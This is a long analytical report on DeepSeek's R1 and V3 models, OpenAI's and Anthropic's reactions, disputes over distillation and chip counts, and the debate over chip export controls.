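Epoch AI uses nearly the same picture to define progress in AI software. Better software shifts the curve left, so a lab can reach a given level with less compute or a higher level with the same compute.

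An invented example shows why OpenAI's researchers found this reassuring. Suppose that a model's score *S* on some test depends on the lab's compute *C* and on the efficiency of its methods *e*:

$$S = 50 + 10\log_{10}(e \times C)$$

Every tenfold increase in compute or efficiency then adds 10 points. A small lab has 1 unit of compute and a large lab has 10. The small lab discovers and publishes a method that is ten times as efficient.

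| Situation | Compute *C* | Efficiency *e* | Score *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab, old method | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Large lab, old method | 10 | 1 | 60 |
| Small lab, new method | 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Large lab, new method | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Large lab, new method and ten times the chips | 100 | 10 | 80 |

For a while the two labs are level at 60, much as R1 and o1 looked roughly level in January. Then the large lab adopts the new method, and its 10-point lead returns. It has no reason to sell its chips, because they put it ahead again. Stephen McAleer, another OpenAI researcher, made this point on X. He wrote that reasoning models could do very well with little compute, and added, "now imagine what you can do with a large amount of compute".

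The tenfold gain in the example is large but not absurd. Epoch AI noted that DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI some months earlier, reached the same conclusion as his former colleagues. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, he argued that savings like DeepSeek's would end up with the companies that had the most computing power, and he expected such savings to cut the price of OpenAI's API by more than 90% over time.

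The example also oversimplifies by assuming that a new method helps equally at every scale. Epoch AI found that this varies a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, while multi-query attention, a smaller change to that design, brought almost no gain in training. OpenAI would gain even more from DeepSeek's improvements than DeepSeek had if they worked best on big budgets, but its old lead would not fully return if they worked best on small ones. In January, nobody outside the labs could tell which was the case. The large lab also has to be able to adopt the method quickly, and some of OpenAI's own staff had doubts about that.

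### The commercial lead

Even if the researchers were right, they had explained how OpenAI could stay ahead but had not shown that customers would pay enough for its lead. Suppose that in the example most customers are satisfied with a score of 60. Before the new method, they had to buy from the large lab. Now either lab can serve them with a tenth of the compute, and only customers who need a score of 70 have a reason to pay more. The large lab will also need 90 more units of compute to gain the next 10 points, whereas the small lab caught up using just one.

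In January, OpenAI was charging 27 times as much for o1's output as DeepSeek charged for R1's, and its lead over freely available models had lasted only a few months. Platformer remarked that in the GPT-3 era, rivals had needed months or longer just to work out OpenAI's methods, which might take a year to reach free models.

A rough calculation suggests that a lack of compute had not been holding the other labs back. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient, and they cluster around three to four times a year. At that pace, a lab with a tenth of a rival's chips would need about two years to make up the difference through efficiency alone. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI first showed o1. It could move that fast because the reasoning stage still needed so little compute that having more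 hardly mattered. On Chen's argument, OpenAI's chips should matter more as that stage requires more compute, and its lead might then last longer than it did over R1. He could well be right, but in January 2025 this was still a prediction.

Altman's claim that compute mattered more than ever also depends on demand. An Epoch AI essay described two possibilities. If AI companies only want to match today's results, greater efficiency lets them spend less on compute. If better models open up new markets, such as agents that can do most remote work, efficiency makes each dollar of compute more productive and companies will race to spend more. The essay's author expected the second outcome, as did Altman, who wrote in his post that the world would want to use "a LOT of ai".

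By March, Altman was no longer relying mainly on having the best model to secure OpenAI's future. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the analyst Ben Thompson asked him which would be worth more in five years, a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model. Altman chose the website. He expected most models to become commodities quickly, except those at "the very, very leading edge". He still listed the best research among OpenAI's sources of advantage, along with cheap computing and a family of products that people would sign in to with one account.

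This answers the commercial question better than anything his researchers said in January, but it makes DeepSeek's week at the top of the App Store look more threatening, because if the audience is worth more than the model, a rival that attracts ChatGPT's users is more dangerous than one that matches o1 on a mathematics exam. Altman told Stratechery that R1 had not really gone viral because of its ability. He thought people were drawn to a free frontier model and to its visible chain of thought, which he called "sort of transfixing". OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning, which left room for a competitor, and in that respect he called DeepSeek "a good wake-up call".

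### WIRED's account of OpenAI

A few hours before OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, WIRED published a report on the mood inside the company, based on accounts from current and former employees. It reported that DeepSeek's success had galvanised staff, but that they also worried OpenAI would fall behind if it did not settle its internal quarrels.

The main quarrel was between the research group, which had made o1, and the people who worked on the chat product. A former employee who had worked on chat told WIRED that "leadership doesn't care about chat", according to Victor Tangermann's Futurism article *OpenAI Staff Turn Guns on Each Other After DeepSeek Humiliation*.

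The two sides also disagreed about code. WIRED reported that the research group had built o1 in an experimental code base called "berry", separate from the one OpenAI used for its main products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not designed the experimental software for commercial use, and that its developers had given up some "experimental rigor" for speed. OpenAI at one point tried to merge it with a second, more reliable set of software, but employees felt that the company never "fully realized" the project. One research employee told WIRED that people who asked why they were not doing the work in the main code base had met "major pushback".

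Such a split can slow a company down in a way that Brown's curve leaves out. When two teams train models with different software, somebody has to rebuild and test one team's improvement before the other can use it. A large lab in that position may take months to benefit from a method that a small lab has published.

WIRED also reported that some of OpenAI's chips had been idle. If so, the company was wasting some of the computing power that Altman had just described as more important than ever. WIRED's sources for these problems were anonymous, and OpenAI disputed parts of the account.

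Some of their claims deserve more trust than others. Employees would know whether their own company had two code bases. A former OpenAI researcher also told WIRED that DeepSeek had used similar reinforcement learning "but they did it with better data and cleaner stack". DeepSeek had published its method but not its training data, so an outsider could not have compared the two companies' data directly. The remark is therefore better evidence of the researcher's frustration with OpenAI than of any advantage DeepSeek had.

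Later interviews lend some support to the complaint about chat. Altman told Stratechery that he had wanted to run a research lab and had not expected to run a big consumer internet company. Chen told Core Memory that "at its core, we're a pure AI research company", and warned against getting lost in efforts to increase profits. Neither man said that he neglected ChatGPT, and Altman clearly valued its audience. But an employee who worked on the chat product and regularly heard such remarks might well conclude that the leadership cared more about research.

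The rift at OpenAI predated R1. The argument over the experimental code base concerned how OpenAI had built o1, which it first released in September 2024. That timing does not fit Tangermann's claim that DeepSeek had rattled OpenAI's staff so badly that it was "causing a major rift". DeepSeek did make the rift more embarrassing, because a small Chinese lab had now produced a comparable model and had publicly explained how.

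### Did OpenAI bring o3-mini forward?

WIRED also mentioned Altman's promise to speed up releases and said that o3-mini was coming ahead of schedule. SiliconANGLE repeated this, describing the early release as a response to R1. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the target had always been the end of January.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 December | Altman previews o3 and o3-mini and says that o3-mini should arrive around the end of January, with o3 "shortly after that" |
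| 20 December | OpenAI's own posts on X promise o3-mini only for "early 2025" |
| 17 January | Altman says OpenAI has finalised a version of o3-mini and will launch it in "a couple of weeks" |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 27 January | Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
| 31 January | WIRED reports that o3-mini is ahead of schedule, the spokesperson says that it is on time, and OpenAI launches it |

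Altman's post of 17 January is the best evidence, because he wrote it three days before R1 came out. Two weeks from that date is 31 January. NDTV's *OpenAI Finalizes 'o3 mini' Reasoning AI Model Version, To Launch It Soon*, a news agency report on the post, also gave the end of January as the existing plan. LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024) reported a vaguer promise of "early 2025", which would have allowed a later launch, but Altman had been more specific at the event itself. In *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, written before the launch, BGR expected OpenAI to keep to its timetable whatever DeepSeek did.

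On the available evidence, the spokesperson was right about the date, but WIRED's sources may have known about a change that wasn't public. Altman's "a couple of weeks" was vague, and OpenAI's internal date could have slipped into February after his post. If managers then returned it to January because of R1, the launch would have been ahead of the internal schedule even though it matched the public one. There is no dated evidence for this, however, and software companies often have to hurry at the end to meet a public deadline.

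Several journalists still saw the launch as a reaction to DeepSeek. Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users* gave the same dates but described the model as arriving "with a sense of urgency", and Tangermann thought the launch was "almost certainly" a response. R1 may well have influenced OpenAI's decision to let free users try o3-mini without affecting the launch date. Altman later told Stratechery that DeepSeek had changed his thinking about what to put in the free tier.

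Altman had promised to bring forward "some releases", so the promise covered more than o3-mini. There is no way to tell whether deep research came early, because OpenAI had announced no launch date for it. The full o3 was delayed. In December, Altman had said it would follow "shortly after" o3-mini. On 31 January, he said it would take "more than a few weeks" but "less than a few months", according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*. In February, he dropped the plan to release it at all. TweakTown covered the reversal in *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims*. OpenAI changed its mind again and released o3 on 16 April, eleven weeks after o3-mini.

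Of the two models with public dates, one came out on time and the more important one came out late, though OpenAI may have hurried other products that it had never announced. Chen later told Core Memory that a lab could always ship a small update to get ahead of a competitor for a few weeks or months, but that he did not consider this a sustainable way to do research.

### "Less of a lead"

A few hours after the launch of o3-mini, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit. VICE reproduced an exchange in which one user raised "this week's elephant, Deepseek" and asked how it changed OpenAI's plans for future models. Altman replied that R1 was "a very good model". He said OpenAI would still produce better models but would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years".

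Altman had promised "much better models" on Monday but only "better" ones on Friday, though he may not have chosen the word deliberately. The second half of his Friday answer, unlike his first post, suggested that OpenAI's position had weakened. In the same session he conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). VICE noted that he and his colleagues left quite a few other questions and accusations about DeepSeek unanswered.

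Altman's concession is consistent with the researchers' argument. Brown and Chen had explained why the company with the most compute should be able to build the best model, but not how far ahead it would be or for how long. Altman accepted that the lead would now be smaller and shorter than before. It was the most credible thing he said about DeepSeek that week, because OpenAI was asking investors for tens of billions of dollars and he had a strong incentive to say the opposite.

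He was soon proved right, although it was Google that overtook OpenAI. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat o3-mini on many benchmarks. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's launch of o3 in April as an attempt "to retake the lead". When Google released Gemini 3 that November, Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI already had equally good models internally and would release them soon.

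## OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek copied its models

Two days after Altman called R1 impressive, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Companies routinely train on the outputs of their own models, but OpenAI objected because its terms of service forbid competitors such as DeepSeek to train on its models' outputs. OpenAI has still not published enough for outsiders to judge how much, if at all, R1 benefited.

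### How distillation works through an API

An API lets a developer's software send questions to a company's model and get text back, at a price per token. To distil the model, the developer sends it many prompts, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes another model on the rest. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of *n* tokens, *y<sub>1</sub>* to *y<sub>n</sub>*, fine-tuning adjusts the student to reduce

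$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds 2.3 to *L* if the student assigned it a probability of 10%, and 0.7 if the probability was 50%. After training on enough examples, the student produces text much like the teacher's and gains some of the teacher's skill on similar problems.

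In distillation, the student model's developer has no access to the teacher model's weights. Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a developer therefore cannot use distillation to steal a whole model, though it can shorten or replace some stages of building one. Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

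Training on another model's answers can also be cheap. DeepSeek's last fine-tuning set for R1 had about 800,000 examples. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, that many answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48,000. OpenAI also charged for o1's hidden reasoning, which would make the total several times higher. The price covers running the model but only a small part of the research behind it, so a competitor could buy some of the results of that research for very little.

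Under OpenAI's terms, customers own the text they receive but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Toner pointed out that a company that does so breaks a contract, and thought a trade-secrets claim was also possible if distillation let a rival recreate a company's training data. Most labs tolerate distillation by academics who don't intend to compete.

Hiding the chain of thought is a technical defence against distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that the big US labs set up, described written reasoning as a prime target. On an AIME problem, o1 might write thousands of tokens of attempts and corrections before reaching the answer, a whole number from 0 to 999. A student model trained on that number alone learns almost nothing about how to find it.

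The defence is only partial, because a developer can still use the teacher's final answers to mark a student model's work during reinforcement learning, or ask the teacher to write out a fresh explanation. In a November 2024 paper, published two months before R1 came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found the paper among more than 300 Chinese documents.

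### What OpenAI said in January 2025

The accusation first drew wide attention when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that rumours had circulated since the release of V3. Users had noticed that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because a model can learn to do this from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on ordinary web pages.

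OpenAI was more cautious than Sacks. It said it had seen "some evidence" of distillation but declined to give details, according to investingLive's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model* (2025), a summary of the Financial Times report. In a statement printed in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), the company said it knew that groups in China were trying to replicate US models by distillation and other means, but it was still reviewing the signs that pointed to DeepSeek. OpenAI also said it took countermeasures, including choosing carefully which abilities to include in the models it released, according to Gülen's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of stealing its AI model* (2025).

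OpenAI did not say which of its models DeepSeek had queried, when, or how often. It also did not say whether the outputs had gone into V3, R1 or an unreleased experiment.

The most specific detail was that in 2024 researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people with suspected links to DeepSeek withdrawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. The timing fits, since DeepSeek was then building V3 and R1. But records of API traffic can show only that somebody collected the text, not what a lab did with it afterwards. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, said OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed that ChatGPT partly trained R1, which is stronger than OpenAI's wording in early 2025.

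### Data and method

Chen praised DeepSeek's method, but DeepSeek could still have trained on text from OpenAI's models. The published procedure helps narrow down the stages of training where that text might have been used.

OpenAI's outputs are least likely to have entered through the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, because the model learned from its own answers and needed no text from a teacher model. They could more easily have entered through V3's training data or through the worked examples and writing samples that DeepSeek used for R1 itself. They might have given R1 a better starting point or a smoother style. But most of R1's gain in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, so the outputs don't explain that gain unless DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is false.

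### The replies

Many people thought the complaint was hypocritical, because OpenAI had trained its own models on vast amounts of other people's writing without asking. Windows Central's headline said OpenAI "fails to see irony", and The New York Times was already suing OpenAI for using its articles. OpenAI could answer that customers agree to its terms when they open an account, whereas most of the writers whose work it used had no contract with it. That gives OpenAI a simpler legal claim but doesn't lessen the writers' grievance. The charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models.

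In a footnote to his 29 January essay, Amodei wrote that he was taking no position on the reports of distillation and would accept DeepSeek's description of how it had trained its model.

In Tokyo on 3 February, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had no plans to sue DeepSeek "right now" and would concentrate on building better products. A lawsuit would probably have forced OpenAI to disclose its evidence, and collecting damages from a company in China would have been difficult.

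DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper with the referees' questions and the team's replies. The researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They conceded that V3's base model was trained on web pages, some of them written by AI, so its training data could have included OpenAI output. In the supplement, they wrote that they had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. They also reported that R1-Zero's kind of training greatly improved a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1.

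That experiment is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour because it doesn't depend on the company's account of its data, and other labs can repeat it. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s reporter that he could not be completely sure R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replications suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough to work without them. DeepSeek could still have copied o1's reasoning even if it didn't need to, and it hasn't released the training data that could settle the matter.

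### OpenAI's letter to the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan on 13 March, after several governments had barred DeepSeek's app from official devices. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also suggested security rules for the countries with the freest access to American AI. These could include a ban on Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks.

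Lehane pointed to Chinese laws that oblige companies to hand over user data. He gave no evidence that the state subsidised or controlled DeepSeek. He also played down R1, rating its reasoning "at best on par with several US models", and cited it mainly as a sign that the American lead was narrowing.

The letter did not mention distillation, so it does not support the charge that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models. One possible reason for the omission is that Lehane was also asking the government to protect AI companies' right to train on copyrighted works, and a complaint about DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's text would have seemed inconsistent with that request. He argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted data freely, and that without the same access for American companies "the race for AI is effectively over".

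### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI raised distillation again in a memo to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), the memo concerned the training of R1's successor. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had found new methods designed to get round its defences.

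The memo was more specific than anything OpenAI had said in January 2025. In passages printed by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. The router claim weakens the objection that DeepSeek could hardly reach OpenAI's service from mainland China, but the passages don't link any particular outputs to R1. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

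Anthropic published its own accusation eleven days later. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, and safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
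| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents |

Anthropic said it had used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In some prompts, the users asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This is a way to get around a hidden chain of thought, although the reconstruction, while plausible, may differ from how the model first reached the answer.

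DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but 150,000 good examples would still be a sizeable addition to a fine-tuning set of 800,000. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the three labs' gains had been "substantial", but the company could not say exactly how large. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because it supports chip export controls and argued that distillation was making Chinese progress look like proof that the controls had failed.

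Anthropic didn't mention R1 or give dates for DeepSeek's campaign in its post. The post is good evidence that people at DeepSeek were willing to distil a competitor's model at some point, but it can't show that they had done so before January 2025.

### The security agencies' advisory

The Trump administration took up the accusation that spring. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo that blamed "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models mostly on actors in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Claims about R1 were also becoming more certain in Congress. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told a House committee that month that DeepSeek had created R1 with a distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper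 that described using external data to improve R1, but that data need not have come from OpenAI.

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made the charge official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They stated outright that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to make training data for R1 and V3, a more direct claim about R1 than any US agency had published before.

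The details fit that claim badly. The agencies listed twelve models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 for R1 and V3, but most of them did not exist when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Released |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
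| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" | Unclear, since OpenAI has sold no models under exactly these names |

The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" to mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025. FDD noted that some developers suspected DeepSeek of training that year's R1 update on Google's Gemini. Even so, the agencies' period ends in mid-2025, and three of the models on the list came out after that.

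Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time for the original R1. Neither is a reasoning model, and o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o to get ordinary answers or grades, but not to learn how o1 reasons. The agencies may have better unpublished evidence. The published evidence makes it somewhat more likely that R1's training data included OpenAI outputs, but it does not support the idea that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning.

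The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of data from distillation. Even billions of tokens would add little to that figure, since a billion cost $60,000 at o1's high price. Distillation saves a lab much more on research and hand-made examples, but the $5.6 million didn't include those costs in the first place.

### China's answer and the dispute over how much it matters

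China dismissed the American claims the next day, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). According to an unnamed US official in AsiaOne's Reuters story of 17 November, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique at private talks in Chengdu in July, before the advisory. The official said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

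Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation had helped. A US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The security agencies had described it as the "critical core" of the six companies' work but published no estimate of how much it contributed. Toner, who accepted the strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, had told the Senate that it was unlikely to be the primary factor. She is probably right about R1, because so much of its improvement came from reinforcement learning.

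In July, China's commerce ministry in turn accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. If any of them distilled R1, they did not break DeepSeek's rules, because DeepSeek had invited everyone to do so.

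## Amodei's essay and the case for chip export controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered people who took R1 as proof that US chip export controls had failed. He thought DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". He wanted the US government to concentrate on restricting access to chips. A lab can distil a competitor's model with little hardware, but it needs thousands of chips to train a strong model of its own.

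Amodei still supported chip export controls after R1. A few weeks before the essay, he had called for stricter controls in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a former White House official. He now had to explain why chips still mattered if a Chinese lab could train a good model for $5.6 million, so he spent much of the essay on the cost of training.

### Why cheaper training leads to bigger budgets

Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as labs put more into training them. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

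Better methods and better chips shift this curve, an idea that Noam Brown of OpenAI also used to defend spending on compute. Amodei measured each improvement by its "compute multiplier", the factor by which it cuts the cost of a given result. With a multiplier of 2, a lab can solve 40% of the tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or spend the same $10 million and get a better model. Amodei wrote that labs typically spend more after such an improvement, because a more intelligent model is so valuable. He said that every leading lab regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10. These compound, so four improvements of 1.2 roughly double a lab's efficiency. He guessed that all the improvements together now multiplied efficiency by about 4 each year.

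The last of Amodei's three "dynamics" is a change in what labs scale up. In 2024, they began scaling the reasoning stage as well as pretraining, and they were still spending so little on it that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought "huge gains". Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could afford to build good reasoning models. He predicted that it would end quickly as labs raised their spending on reasoning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He also guessed that R1 had been "probably very cheap" to make from V3, and the cost of $294,000 that DeepSeek reported in September 2025 supports his guess.

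### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He then worked out how much less V3 should have cost if DeepSeek had merely kept up with the usual pace of progress.

Training costs fall about fourfold a year, and Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay. An equally good model should therefore have cost a quarter to a third as much to train by then. Amodei put V3 about "2x" behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, which means that a lab could have reached V3's level with half of Sonnet's budget. Together, the fourfold and twofold reductions mean that V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without any unusual breakthrough.

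He didn't give Sonnet's exact cost. The table tries several values that fit "a few $10M's".

| If Sonnet cost | An on-trend V3 would cost | Sonnet's cost divided by V3's reported $5.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2.5 million | 3.6 |
| $30 million | $3.8 million | 5.4 |
| $40 million | $5.0 million | 7.1 |
| $50 million | $6.3 million | 8.9 |

If Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, V3 cost slightly more than the trend predicted. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", which implies that Sonnet did cost less than that amount.

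Of the inputs, only V3's cost came from a published calculation, and Amodei took it at face value. The fourfold annual fall was his guess, but other estimates support it. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), wrote that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, while hardware doubles in performance per dollar every two years. Together, these trends come to a factor of 4 a year:

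$$2^{12/8} \times 2^{12/24} \approx 2.83 \times 1.41 \approx 4$$

Amodei's assumption about timing is less secure. He allowed a full year of progress to reach an expected cost reduction of 8 times, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and he described it as close to US models 7 to 10 months older. If training costs fall fourfold a year, 7 to 10 months of progress makes training 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper. Doubling that for V3's lower quality gives an expected factor of 4.5 to 6.3. If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 was therefore somewhat cheaper than the trend.

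The most doubtful input is the "2x" for quality, which was Amodei's judgement of a competitor's model. He called it generous to DeepSeek and said that Sonnet was far better at real-world coding. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, however, accepted that V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, though it noted that GPT-4o was by then an old model. If V3 had been fully as good as Sonnet, only seven months of progress had separated them and Sonnet had cost $50 million, V3 would have beaten the trend by a factor of about four, equal to an extra year of progress. That would have been a considerable achievement, but far below the ratio of hundreds that alarmed investors.

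Amodei's main conclusion therefore holds even if several of his estimates are wrong. The Washington think tank CSIS reached the same conclusion a few weeks later in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It said that DeepSeek's costs continued a long trend and that the surprise was that a Chinese lab had achieved them, which Amodei had called "geopolitically significant".

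### Why Amodei rated V3 above R1

Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and said people should have taken notice a month earlier, as Anthropic had. He found R1 "much less interesting" as engineering because its added reasoning stage essentially replicated what OpenAI had done with o1.

He credited V3 with pushing mixture of experts further than before and with better management of the key-value cache. As a model generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This cache grows with the conversation and takes up scarce memory on the chips. DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version, which Patel and colleagues estimated cuts the memory needed by about 93%, so the same hardware can serve more users. DeepSeek had already introduced the technique in V2 in May 2024.

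Amodei's essay doesn't mention R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Some readers considered it DeepSeek's most important result. The leading labs may already have known that such training could work, but OpenAI had not published its method for o1, so the finding was new to everyone else. The omission makes R1 look more like a copy than it was. It doesn't weaken Amodei's wider argument, since a simple training method would help explain how several labs could build reasoning models so cheaply.

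*Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, gave R1 more weight than Amodei did. R1's open release had made the reasoning technique available to developers worldwide. V3 was the greater engineering advance, but R1 posed more of a problem for export controls, which restrict chips and cannot withdraw a published method.

### The claim of "50,000 H100s"

When Amodei disputed the low cost of DeepSeek's model, people were already arguing about whether DeepSeek had more chips than it admitted. TipRanks' *Musk and Scale AI's CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips* traced this argument to a CNBC interview on 23 January with Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* quoted Wang's "understanding" that DeepSeek had "about fifty thousand H100s" and could not discuss them because of the export controls.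 Elon Musk seemed to agree with Wang.

This was a serious accusation, because the H100 has never been legal to sell to China. Nvidia contradicted it in a statement that Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

Amodei had also spoken of "50,000 H100's" in some interviews. In a footnote to his essay, he withdrew this as "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". The reports had concerned 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 but also two weaker chips that Nvidia made for China. Two days later, Patel and colleagues made the same distinction. CSIS published the fullest breakdown of SemiAnalysis's estimate:

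| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China | Main difference from the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | Never | |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 | Same processing power, slower links between chips |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, as of January 2025 | Much less processing power, more and faster memory |

DeepSeek's parent company had also bought about 10,000 older A100 chips before the controls began. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the figures. Patel and colleagues believed the lab shared the chips with its parent's trading business, so it may not have had all of them available for AI work.

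Lin and Heim put the H20's processing power at less than a sixth of the H100's. On that basis, 30,000 H20s equal about 4,500 H100s, and the whole Hopper fleet equals about 24,500. Even if Wang had the right number of chips, his claim therefore overstated DeepSeek's computing power for training by a factor of about two.

Amodei wrote that the correction "doesn't change the situation much", but it weakens one of his other points. He had compared the 50,000 chips with the big US labs' fleets, which he guessed were two to three times as large, and concluded that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained". If those fleets were mainly H100s, the gap in processing power was more like four to six times. The gap was smaller for running trained models, which depends heavily on memory and suits the H20.

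The H800's slow connections are also the best reason to believe DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3. CSIS, following the analyst Ben Thompson, pointed out that many of the lab's innovations are well suited to chips with this limitation. A lab with 50,000 H100s would have had little need for those innovations.

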